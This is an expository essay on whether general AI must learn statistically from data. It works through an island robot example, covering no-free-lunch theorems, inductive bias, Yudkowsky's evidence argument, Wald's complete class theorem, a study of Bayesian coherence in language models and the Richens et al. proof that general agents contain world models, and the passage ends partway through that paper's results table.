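# Must general AI learn statistically from data? What the requirement rules out and what it leaves open

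## What the claim says, and three versions of it

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions written by a programmer. Today's best-known AI systems are made this way. They are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers that their makers tune on huge collections of text, images or recorded actions. Many people argue that any general AI would have to be made in some such way. A general AI is a system that performs well across many tasks and environments, including ones its makers did not describe to it. The argument is that its makers cannot supply an answer in advance for everything it will meet, so it has to get some answers from what it observes, and doing that requires statistics. On this view, future AI cannot be wholly unlike today's neural networks.

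The argument combines claims of very different strength, and a small example helps separate them. Suppose a robot has to gather food on an island that no botanist has visited. It can answer ten yes/no questions about any plant, such as whether the fruit is red, the leaves are hairy, or the stem leaks white sap. It also carries a slow test kit that shows for certain whether a plant is edible. The ten questions distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possible kinds of plant. Suppose also that any two plants with the same ten answers are either both edible or both poisonous.

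### The parts of a learning problem

A function is a rule that gives one output for each input. The robot's input is a string of ten answers, and its output is "edible" or "poisonous". The robot uses the kit to collect data, which are pairs of a string and its verdict, or label. Function estimation, also called function approximation, means using such pairs to choose a rule that maps new strings to verdicts. To compare rules, the robot needs a score for how wrong each one is, called a loss. The simplest loss here is the fraction of tested kinds that a rule gets wrong.

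The hypothesis class is the set of rules the robot can choose from. It might contain only rules of the form "edible if the fruit is red and the leaves are not hairy", which require particular answers to some questions and ignore the others. Each of the ten questions has three settings (must be yes, must be no, ignore), so there are 3^10 = 59,049 such rules. A class containing every possible rule would be vastly larger.

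Often several rules in the class fit the data equally well. Whatever makes the robot prefer one of them is its inductive bias or, in Bayesian terms, its prior. Gordon and desJardins distinguish two kinds of bias, the limits on which rules a learner can express and its order of preference among those it can. A robot that can express every rule but tries short ones first has no bias of the first kind and a strong bias of the second. Wilson (2024), in *How do we build a general intelligence?*, draws nearly the same distinction between the solutions that are possible for a learner and those that are likely.

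Generalisation is performing well on inputs that were not among the examples. It is the purpose of learning, since a robot that only remembered its tests would be useless when faced with a new plant. A statistical learner is a system whose outputs come to depend on sampled evidence in a way that lowers its expected error on cases it has not seen.

### What a neural network adds

A neural network is one adjustable family of functions. A simple one has the form

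g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

where x is the input (ten zeros and ones, for the robot), A and C are tables of numbers called weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a fixed function that puts a bend in the result, such as "replace anything negative with zero". Each row of A, with its offset and its bend, makes one unit, and the units together form a hidden layer. If g(x) comes out above zero, the verdict is "edible". Different numbers in A, b and C give different rules. Deeper networks stack several such layers.

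Gradient descent is the usual way to choose the weights and offsets. Training starts from random values and computes, for each one, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Engineers use a smooth loss that gives credit for being nearly right, because a plain count of mistakes changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. In the common stochastic variant, each step uses a random batch of the examples. The procedure is practical because, as *Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* explains, a network's layered structure allows a computer to compute all the slopes efficiently.

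Such a family can express a wide range of functions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out the theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989, the best-known form of the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance ε, there is a network with a single hidden layer whose output stays within ε of f everywhere on that region, provided that the layer may have as many units as it needs. Cybenko's σ was S-shaped, but later versions of the theorem allow almost any nonlinear σ.

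Bernstein, in a deep-learning lecture at MIT in 2024, proved a related result that shows why. Bernstein assumed that the slope of f never exceeds L, cut the interval from 0 to 1 into N strips, and put a rectangle on each strip, with its top left corner touching the curve. Within a strip, the curve can move at most L/N away from the top of the rectangle, so the gap between them is at most a triangle of area L/(2N²). The N gaps together come to at most L/(2N), which shrinks as N grows. A small network can imitate each rectangle, and a further layer adds the rectangles up. With d inputs instead of one, the construction needs on the order of (L/ε)^d units, which is ten billion for ten inputs and L/ε = 10. Bernstein presented this as a teaching example and expected that knowledge of a problem's structure would allow far smaller networks.

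The argument is even simpler for yes/no inputs. Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 5* points out that single units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so any logical circuit can be translated into a network. For every rule the robot could need, there is therefore a network that computes it.

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses, however, that the existence of excellent parameters does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach them. Suppose a plant on the island is edible exactly when an odd number of its ten answers are "yes". Computer scientists call this rule parity. Changing any single answer reverses the result, so the plants most similar to a given plant are misleading guides to whether it is edible. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* reports an experiment in which researchers hand-designed a deep network capable of representing parity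 for inputs of 16 to 128 bits, then trained it on a random subset of the cases. They concluded that gradient methods basically cannot learn parity from a subset.

Bernstein's lecture separates three questions: whether a network that fits the data exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. Cybenko's theorem is only about the first. Data alone do surprisingly little to ensure that a network does well on unseen data.

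### A thousand labels and sixteen million rules

If the robot has complete freedom, its hypothesis class contains every possible rule. A rule may assign either verdict to each of the 1,024 kinds, so there are 2^1024 rules, a number with 309 digits. Each time the robot tests a new kind, it eliminates the half of the remaining rules that had that kind wrong. After 1,000 tests, 2^24 (16,777,216) rules still fit the data perfectly, one for each way of filling in the 24 missing verdicts.

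For each of the 24 untested kinds, 8,388,608 of the surviving rules make it edible and the same number make it poisonous, so after a thousand tests the robot knows no more about that plant than it did on landing. Testing one kind settles only that kind, because the remaining 2^23 rules still split evenly on each of the other 23. Clever guessing doesn't help either. Whatever 24 verdicts the robot writes down, one surviving rule agrees with all of them, one disagrees with all of them, and the average over the surviving rules is 12 mistakes.

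This is a simple case of a no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the general result that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight. For yes/no verdicts that error is one half. The equality holds even for absurd methods such as "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation, the standard practice, holds back some data and chooses the learner that predicts them best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the learner that predicts them worst, and it does just as well on Wolpert's average.

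Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object to averaging over all targets with equal weight. They argue that this amounts to assuming a universe where learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that no algorithm learns anything in it. Wolpert had argued that anyone who favours an algorithm should show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he needs to justify his equal weighting too, and has not done so. They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, and without one, data support no conclusion about new cases.

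A bias can greatly improve how well a learner generalizes from the same data. Suppose the robot is again restricted to 59,049 rules, and a plant is edible if its fruit is red and its leaves are not hairy. Every other rule of that form differs from the true one on at least 128 of the 1,024 kinds. Only 24 kinds are untested, so the 1,000 tests eliminate every rule but the true one, and the robot labels all 24 correctly. But if edibility depends on parity, no rule in the restricted class fits, and the same bias prevents the robot from learning the true rule.

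In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) disagree with readers who take the theorem to mean that every task needs its own specially built learner, which would be bad news for general AI of any kind. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Nearly all strings have no program much shorter than themselves. By the bound they cite, at most one in 512 of the robot's 2^1024 rules has a description even ten bits shorter than the full table of 1,024 verdicts. Real datasets, however, compress well across very different subjects, so a learner that can express almost anything but leans towards simple rules could do well on a wide range of real problems. To support this, Goldblum and colleagues fed tables of figures on airline delays and advertising clicks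 into networks designed for images, and proved that the networks generalise there too, although such tables have no spatial structure.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the island one in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their inputs had seven bits, giving 128 cases. They labelled 64 of these, so about 2 × 10^19 rules still fitted. A learner that chose at random among those rules did no better than chance on the other 64 cases, but trained networks did much better when the target rule was simple. Widening the spread of a network's starting weights weakened its preference for simple rules, and the weakened networks did markedly worse on the simpler targets. All the networks did poorly on very complex targets. This is a toy setting, but it is useful because the researchers varied the preference for simple rules while the number of rules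 that fitted stayed the same.

### Three claims that sound alike

With these pieces in hand, the requirement comes apart into three versions.

The weak version is that a system's knowledge of contingent facts, those that might have been otherwise, must trace back to data somewhere in its own history or its designers'. Suppose a botanist had visited the island after all and the robot's makers had copied her table of 1,024 verdicts into its memory. The robot would learn and estimate nothing, but the weak version would still hold because the botanist did the testing. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this version when he argues that accurate beliefs require evidence.

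The middle version is that a general AI must itself estimate functions from data. The robot with the copied table is not a counterexample, because it isn't general. On a second island, where red fruit is harmless and white sap is harmful, its table would be wrong and it would poison somebody. The strong version is that a general AI must be a neural network trained in much the same way as today's.

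An argument for one version can easily be mistaken for proof of another. The counting example shows only that 1,000 verdicts leave the other 24 open unless a bias closes them. It doesn't show who has to do the testing or supply the bias, so it doesn't prove the middle version. Getting from the weak version to the middle one requires the further premise that the makers of a general AI cannot build in enough beforehand. The definition of general AI supports this premise, since it includes environments that nobody described to the system, but doesn't prove it. For example, a robot with a good theory of plant chemistry might analyse the sap of a strange plant and deduce that the plant is poisonous. It would be using an observation, but it would not be estimating a rule from labelled examples. How far a system can get with stored knowledge and deduction depends on the world and on engineering,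 so we can't determine it by counting rules.

The universal approximation theorem does not establish the strong version. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the argument that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, that a large enough network can represent any such function, and that a network can therefore be intelligent. It correctly replies that the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training on finite data will find them. More simply, showing that a network can be intelligent does not show that only a network can. The rectangles in Bernstein's proof approximate the same functions without a network, and a table of 1,024 verdicts can represent any rule about the island exactly.

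A better case for something like the strong version rests on the track record of deep learning (the use of many-layered networks). *Magna Alta Doctrina*, a forum post, claims that deep learning has won, and that the debate over the road to general AI is now mostly among people who accept it. A long run of success is a fair reason to bet on a method, but the strong version needs a reason why nothing else could work.

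People also make the opposite mistake. Someone who builds a capable learner without gradient descent has refuted the strong version, and may then claim that statistics is unnecessary. But the result is not evidence against the middle version.

The claim is ambiguous partly because "statistical" has two senses. In the narrow sense it means fitting parameters to minimise average loss, which is how engineers train neural networks. In the broad sense it covers any statistical learner as defined above, including many that fit no parameters. Wilson's slides describe one of these, a Bayesian learner, which keeps all the rules that fit the data and weights each by its probability given the data, instead of choosing a single best rule. On the island, the probability that an untested plant is edible would be the total weight of the surviving rules that make it edible. If the 16,777,216 survivors all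 weigh the same, that probability is always one half, and the robot can do no better than toss a coin. If the weight halves with every extra bit that a rule takes to write down, the short rules dominate and the probabilities can differ from one half. This procedure does not use gradient descent on a loss. Wilson notes that one can regard ordinary training as a crude approximation to it, with all the weight on a single setting of the parameters.

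The plausibility of the middle version therefore depends on the sense of the word. Read narrowly, this version is far more doubtful, because the Bayesian robot learns about its island without fitting anything. Read broadly, it is much more plausible, but it permits such a variety of machines that "statistical learner" may predict almost nothing about any one of them. The differences that matter to the robot's owner are how many plants it has to test, how much computation it needs, what it does with a plant unlike any it has tried, and whether anybody can read and correct its rule before anyone eats.

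## Yudkowsky's argument that accurate beliefs require evidence

Yudkowsky defends the weak version with an analogy to physics. Anyone who saw a wheel turning day and night with no visible power supply would look for a hidden battery. *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, treats accurate beliefs the same way. Suppose a mind starts out knowing nothing about some part of its surroundings, and its beliefs later match that part, to the extent of 10 bits in Yudkowsky's example. In between, the mind must have encountered evidence, and at least some of that evidence must have moved its beliefs in the right direction. Otherwise the match would have come from nothing, which Yudkowsky thinks is as improbable as a glass of hot water turning itself into ice cubes and electricity.

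The essay concludes that such a mind must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian". The name refers to Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(H) · P(E|H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(E|H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A theorem of information theory implies that accurate beliefs depend on evidence. It is much less clear whether a mind that depends on evidence is therefore Bayesian.

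### How much a reading can supply

The entropy of an unknown X, written H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain X is. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, its entropy is 3 bits, because three reliable yes/no answers are enough to find it. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

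Now suppose that the box X affects a robot's sensor readings Y, that the readings affect the robot's verdict Z, and that the box has no other route to the verdict. The data-processing inequality then states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because the verdict doesn't depend on the box once the readings are fixed. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). However much computing the robot does, its verdict can't contain more information about the box than its readings did. This proof makes the thermodynamics in Yudkowsky's essay unnecessary.

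For an example with numbers, suppose the island robot's makers packed its plant-testing kit in one of eight boxes at random and nobody noted which. The robot has a scanner that answers questions such as "is the kit in an odd-numbered box?", and each answer is right 90% of the time. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, calls the standard model of such a device a binary symmetric channel: each bit comes through correctly with probability 1 − f and flipped with probability f. With f = 0.1, one reading carries at most

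1 − (0.1 log₂ 10 + 0.9 log₂ (1/0.9)) = 0.53 bits

Five readings carry at most 2.66 bits and six at most 3.19, so at least six readings are needed to supply 3 bits. This limit is the same for a neural network, a rulebook or a person, and choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't raise it. After five readings, at least 0.34 bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, which converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate, any machine that takes five readings will name the wrong box at least 3.8% of the time.

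Practical schemes do worse than the limit. Suppose the robot numbers the boxes 0 to 7 in binary and asks once about each of the three digits. It gets 1.59 bits and names the right box 73% of the time (0.9³). If it asks about each digit three times and takes the majority answer, it is right 92% of the time, but the nine readings supply only 2.59 bits because repeated readings of the same digit are partly redundant.

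A robot without a scanner could still guess, and would be right one time in eight. This is consistent with the argument, because mutual information measures how the verdict varies with the box across all the cases that might have arisen, and a blind guess doesn't vary with the box at all. A robot with the box number already in its memory would be right every time, but only because somebody had looked, as with the botanist's table.

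Animals may get some of their knowledge in a similar way. *Troubles with Bayesianism* (Mandelbaum, 2018) describes a 1966 experiment by Garcia and Koelling in which rats learned from a single experience that a taste signals nausea, but could not learn that a light and a sound do. If the expectation that tastes signal nausea is innate, the rat's ancestors gathered the evidence for it rather than the rat itself, in the sense that those with the wrong expectations left fewer descendants. The weak version therefore has to count evidence from a system's whole history, whereas Yudkowsky's essay starts with a mind that knows nothing.

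The argument also does not apply to truths that could not have been otherwise. A calculator can compute the thousandth prime without evidence, because the answer is the same in every possible world and so has zero entropy.

### Depending on evidence without being Bayesian

A verdict can carry mutual information about the truth and still usually be wrong. If the robot asks once about each digit and then reverses every answer, its verdict still carries 1.59 bits about the box, but the robot names the right box once in a thousand tries. Yudkowsky's essay avoids this problem by requiring that evidence move beliefs in the right direction at least some of the time. But "statistical learner" already means something close to a system whose state tends to move towards the truth as evidence comes in, so "vaguely Bayesian" adds nothing to the claim if it means no more than that.

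A stricter interpretation would require the system to reach the same result as Bayes' rule. After one reading of "odd", a robot that began with equal probabilities should give each odd-numbered box 22.5% and each even-numbered one 2.5%. After one reading for each digit, it should favour the box whose number matches the three readings. A much cruder robot could make the same choice without computing any probabilities, by writing down the three digits as read and going to the box with that number.

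Mandelbaum distinguishes the two robots by levels of explanation. A computational Bayesian claims only that Bayes' rule describes the best solution to a problem, while an algorithmic Bayesian claims that the mind actually works that way. Mandelbaum knows of no theorist who thinks people carry an explicit copy of the rule and apply it, since updating every hypothesis at every instant would be intractable. He cites a calculation that a Bayesian model of language learning would require infants to process 900 imaginary syllable triplets per second. Bayesian psychologists therefore look for approximations that need less computation, such as drawing a few samples from the probabilities instead of computing them all.

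Calling both robots Bayesian would hide a difference that matters to a robot's owner. The crude robot opens its chosen box without estimating how likely it is to be right. The other computes a 73% probability that its choice is right, so it can take more readings when opening the wrong box would have serious consequences.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald gave a more exact reason to expect good decision-makers to look Bayesian. A procedure's risk, in Wald's sense, is its average loss in a given state of the world. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if nothing dominates it, and Bayes if it minimizes average risk under some prior over the states. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under certain conditions, for every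 procedure that is not Bayes, some Bayes procedure has equal or lower risk in every state.

*Complete Class*, a forum essay, explains the finite case with an example that fits the island. Suppose food is either uphill or on the shore. Searching the right place yields 10 meals, searching the wrong one yields 1, and staying put yields 2 either way. Staying put is not the best choice under any prior, because one of the two searches always averages at least 5.5 meals. It is also inadmissible, because a robot that tosses a coin to decide where to search averages 5.5 meals wherever the food is, and so dominates one that stays put.

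The general proof plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are its results in the possible worlds. Since a robot may randomise between policies, the achievable points form a convex region. If a policy is admissible, no point in the region improves on it, and a line (or, with more than two worlds, a hyperplane) separates the region from the points that would improve on it. The slope of that line gives the relative weight of each world, and these weights are the prior under which the policy is Bayes-optimal.

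The proof assumes finitely many worlds and actions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, describe what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose the unknown could be any real number, the readings have bell-shaped errors, and the loss is the squared error. The average of the readings is admissible, but no prior makes it Bayes. It is only the limit of Bayes procedures with ever wider priors. Charles Stein showed that in several dimensions such limits need not be admissible.

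Wald's abstract includes the phrase "some weak conditions". Duanmu and Roy quote a version for a single round of observation. It requires that the unknown lie in a closed, bounded region, that the probabilities of the observations and the losses vary continuously, that the set of actions be compact, and that every prior have a unique best procedure. They call the conditions of a related Wald theorem quite strong. Their own result removes such restrictions, but does so by allowing infinitesimal probabilities and counting a procedure as Bayes if its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the best.

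*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Wald's theorem makes this assumption by giving every outcome a numerical loss. But someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with preferences like these, so it can't show that every agent that avoids dominated policies maximises expected utility.

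A bigger difficulty with using the theorem to show that learning is necessary is that it allows policies that ignore the evidence. Suppose a robot takes three readings, one per digit, and then names box 5 whatever they were. It is never wrong when the kit is in box 5, and any policy that sometimes named another box would sometimes be wrong in that case, so no policy dominates it. It is also a Bayes policy if the prior weight on box 5 is 1,000 times that on each other box, because three contrary readings favour a rival by at most 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, which isn't enough to change the verdict. The robot therefore satisfies Wald's criterion with a prior that excludes no box, even though its verdict has no mutual information with the location of the kit.

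A system can also learn a good deal and still fall short of Wald's standard. Suppose a robot takes nine readings, three per digit, but uses only the first for each digit. It learns something about the box, but a robot that takes the majority for each digit dominates it, because the second robot is right 92% of the time and the first 73%, wherever the kit is. Being Bayes in Wald's sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. His theorem is a reason not to waste evidence, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that a mind needs evidence.

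### The critique of strong Bayesianism

All this is compatible with the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should guide how we think about less capable agents. *Against strong bayesianism*, another forum essay, criticises that view but does not object to Bayesian statistics as a tool.

The essay's main comparison is with Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists of a gigantic lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, Blockhead would behave like an ideal superintelligence for that long, yet studying it would reveal almost nothing about how a thinking machine works. The essay argues that an ideal Bayesian is similarly unlike a real reasoner, because to be sure of including the truth it has to consider every possible way the universe could be, as in Solomonoff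 induction, a method that weighs all computable hypotheses. The essay holds that simulating every possible universe is a different activity from thinking, even if the results agree in the limit of infinite computing power.

In a fictional dialogue, Alice then tries to follow the advice to be "more Bayesian" literally. She asks whether she should stop updating on old evidence, since ideal Bayesians don't; spend her time on evil demons, since they consider every hypothesis; and work out her probabilities to more decimal places, since theirs are exact. Bob, the Bayesian, tells her each time to use common sense. The essay infers that the advice relies mostly on common sense, although the mathematics gets the credit.

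In reply to the essay, one reader compared the ideal Bayesian to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency, which nobody can build but a good engine designer ought to know about. Another observed, with some sarcasm, that the same argument would also rule out much of thermodynamics and the analysis of algorithms by their behaviour on very large inputs. The essay's author conceded that the success of such analysis of algorithms had not been obvious in advance, and replied that it is hard to tell beforehand which idealisations will be useful. A third reader cited the fastest known methods for multiplying very large matrices, which are impractical at ordinary sizes.

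The most persuasive reply came from a reader who had worked on a company's spelling and grammar checker. Its code had grown messy over the years, but he recognised that underneath, it multiplied a prior by a likelihood. Two exponents that earlier engineers had fitted to data then looked wrong, because there was no good reason for them to differ. He investigated and found that some of the test data had leaked into the training data. Fixing the evaluation and keeping the exponents equal improved the checker. Here "this is Bayesian" was a substantive description because it led to a specific and useful prediction about the program.

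Yudkowsky's essay qualifies its slogans by warning that someone who knows only that a process is Bayesian, without knowing how, has "nothing but a password". We can explain how the grammar checker is Bayesian, but not how Blockhead is. The weak version still covers Blockhead, because its makers would have needed an immense amount of evidence to fill in the table.

Mandelbaum argues that people sometimes become more confident of a belief after receiving evidence against it, which no approximation to Bayes' rule should produce when working normally. This would be a serious problem for the theory that all mental processing is Bayesian. Yudkowsky claims only that the parts of a mind that help it reach the truth have some Bayesian structure, which implies so little about how any given mind works that Mandelbaum's finding would not contradict it.

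### A test on language models

Researchers can at least measure how closely a trained network's updates follow Bayes' rule. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this for language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is four times as probable given one hypothesis as given another should shift the odds between them by a factor of four. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the logarithm of the shift that Bayes' rule requires and the logarithm of the shift the model actually made.

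In the researchers' sample category, novelists, each hypothesis completes the sentence "My favourite author is" with a name such as Jane Austen or Charles Dickens, and the evidence includes a professed liking for subtle irony. The prior is the probability that a model assigns to a name before the evidence is given, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the evidence when the name comes first. The researchers computed these three probabilities in separate runs. They used GPT-4o to write the material for ten categories, each with at least five hypotheses, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model.

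The table gives the results for a small and a large model from each of the five families tested. The slope is the size of the actual shift relative to the required one, so a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope | Shifts in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
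| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard capability benchmarks. It trended upward during training in the Pythia family, whose developers released copies from different stages of training, but this trend was not statistically significant.

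So larger models were more coherent but far from ideal. Every model in the table shifted its odds by less than half of what Bayes' rule required, and even the best moved them the wrong way about a quarter of the time. The correlation coefficient partly hides how small the shifts were, because a model that always made exactly one third of the required shift would have a perfect correlation of 1. The researchers chose correlation because the obvious alternative, squared error, has a worse flaw, since a model that gave every word the same probability would get a perfect score despite having learned nothing. They suspect that an error-based measure explains why Fluri and colleagues (2023) found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

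The largest model had under 15 billion parameters, and none had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so these results may not hold for today's leading systems. The probability a model assigns to a string of words also may not be a good measure of what the model believes. Even so, the finding fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a system can acquire some Bayesian structure without being programmed with Bayes' rule. The experiment can't show that such structure is necessary, and it tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

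### When the makers don't know the answer

The evidence argument establishes the weak version. That version holds even if a mind invents its theories before observing anything, as the physicist David Deutsch believes minds do, because the mind would still need observations to discard the wrong ones.

The middle version still needs the premise that a general AI encounters facts its makers could not supply. When nobody knows where the kit is, the robot has to take the readings itself, and the lower limit of six applies to it.

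Those missing facts must also include regularities, because finding the kit with a scanner, like analysing a plant's sap, doesn't involve estimating a rule from examples. The same counting applies when the robot has to learn the rule for which plants are edible. Choosing among the 59,049 rules of the previous section takes 15.85 bits, and one test with the kit supplies at most 1 bit, so no robot can be sure of finding the right rule in fewer than 16 tests. It will usually need many more, because a given plant is edible under only 1.7% of those rules. The first test will therefore almost certainly come out "poisonous" and supplies just 0.13 bits.

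Makers who knew more plant chemistry could reduce the number of tests by ruling out most of the candidates beforehand. The limit applies equally to neural networks and every alternative, so a different kind of learning machine would not avoid it, and the limit does not support the strong version.

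## The proof that general agents contain a model of their world

The location of the test kit is a single fact, and a robot can find it without learning any general rule. A robot with many different goals also needs to know regularities, such as how often each of its actions works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if you can see which action a sufficiently capable agent with many goals chooses for each one, you can calculate, within a known margin of error, how its surroundings respond to its actions.

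The theorem bears on an old disagreement in AI about whether an agent needs a model of its world. A model-based agent stores an explicit predictor of what its actions will do and plans with it, while a model-free agent chooses actions directly from its situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. Richens and colleagues accept that model-free agents have since done well on many tasks, but argue that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of tasks has a model anyway.

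### Worlds, goals and competence

The theorem assumes that the environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. For example, the island might have a pool where each cast of the robot's net catches a fish with probability 0.3, no matter how many times the robot has cast before.

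A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of basic goals, and its depth n is the number of basic goals in the series. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

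An agent here is a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and the current goal and returns an action. The theorem assumes that the agent satisfies a regret bound, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have coherent preferences, and it assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

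### Working out a probability from a choice of flag

Suppose the robot also carries a green flag and a red flag. Its goal is either to raise the green flag and then catch a fish on at most k of 100 casts, or to raise the red flag and then catch a fish on more than k. The goal has depth 201, with one link for the flag and two for each cast (make the cast, get the required result). There is no deadline, so the robot can always return to the pool for another cast. The only decision that affects its chances is which flag to raise.

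The number of successful casts follows a binomial distribution. When k is 29, the robot would succeed 54% of the time with the red flag and 46% with the green one. When k is 30, green would succeed 55% of the time. A perfect robot therefore raises red for every k up to 29 and green from 30 upwards, so an observer can estimate the probability of a fish as 30/100. The observer doesn't have to watch any fishing, because the estimate depends only on the robot's first action, raising a flag. Asking about every k takes about a hundred questions, but halving the remaining range each time takes only seven.

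A less capable robot can switch flags a little early or late. It can raise green only if the chance of at most k fish is at least (1 − δ) times the chance of more than k, and the same rule applies to red with the two chances swapped. The table shows where the robot can switch to green when the true probability is 0.3, and the largest error the theorem allows.

| δ | Lowest k for which the robot raises green | Theorem's limit on the error |
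|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.145 |

The general bound, where P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To prove this, Richens and colleagues show that at the switching point k\*, the probability of k\* or fewer successes and the probability of k\* or more are each at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A version of Chebyshev's inequality then limits how far k\* can lie from the average number of successes. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than this bound, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n. Even a robot with δ = 0.9 must be accurate if it can pursue long enough goals. The limit in the last row of the table falls to 0.014 with 10,000 casts instead of 100.

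The bound is less informative about rare events. If one cast in 1,000 brings up an eel, a perfect robot asked about eels in 100 casts will bet on none and be right 90% of the time. It would make the same bet if the pool had no eels, so the observer would estimate the probability as zero. Imperfect agents, or agents whose goals are not very long, may have no model of such rare transitions.

Wald's criterion, in the previous section, allowed a robot that named box 5 whatever its scanner showed, but the regret bound excludes robots like that. A robot that always raised the red flag would be certain to fail when k is 100, because it can't catch fish on more than 100 of 100 casts. A robot that assumed a probability of one half would raise red when k is 40 and succeed about 1% of the time, although green would have succeeded about 99% of the time.

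### Agents with one-step goals

No comparable result holds for an agent whose goals must all be achieved at the next step, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. If the robot's goal is to catch a fish now and the spear works better than the net, it should choose the spear, whether the probabilities of success are 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.01.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent put no limit on any transition probability. Their proof uses a world where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Agents therefore need transition probabilities only when they must compare one series of events with another.

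### The experiment

To test the extraction in practice, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They used a simpler procedure than the one in the proof, with goals that set a run of successes against a run of failures. The table gives the mean error in the extracted probabilities.

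| Greatest goal depth used | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

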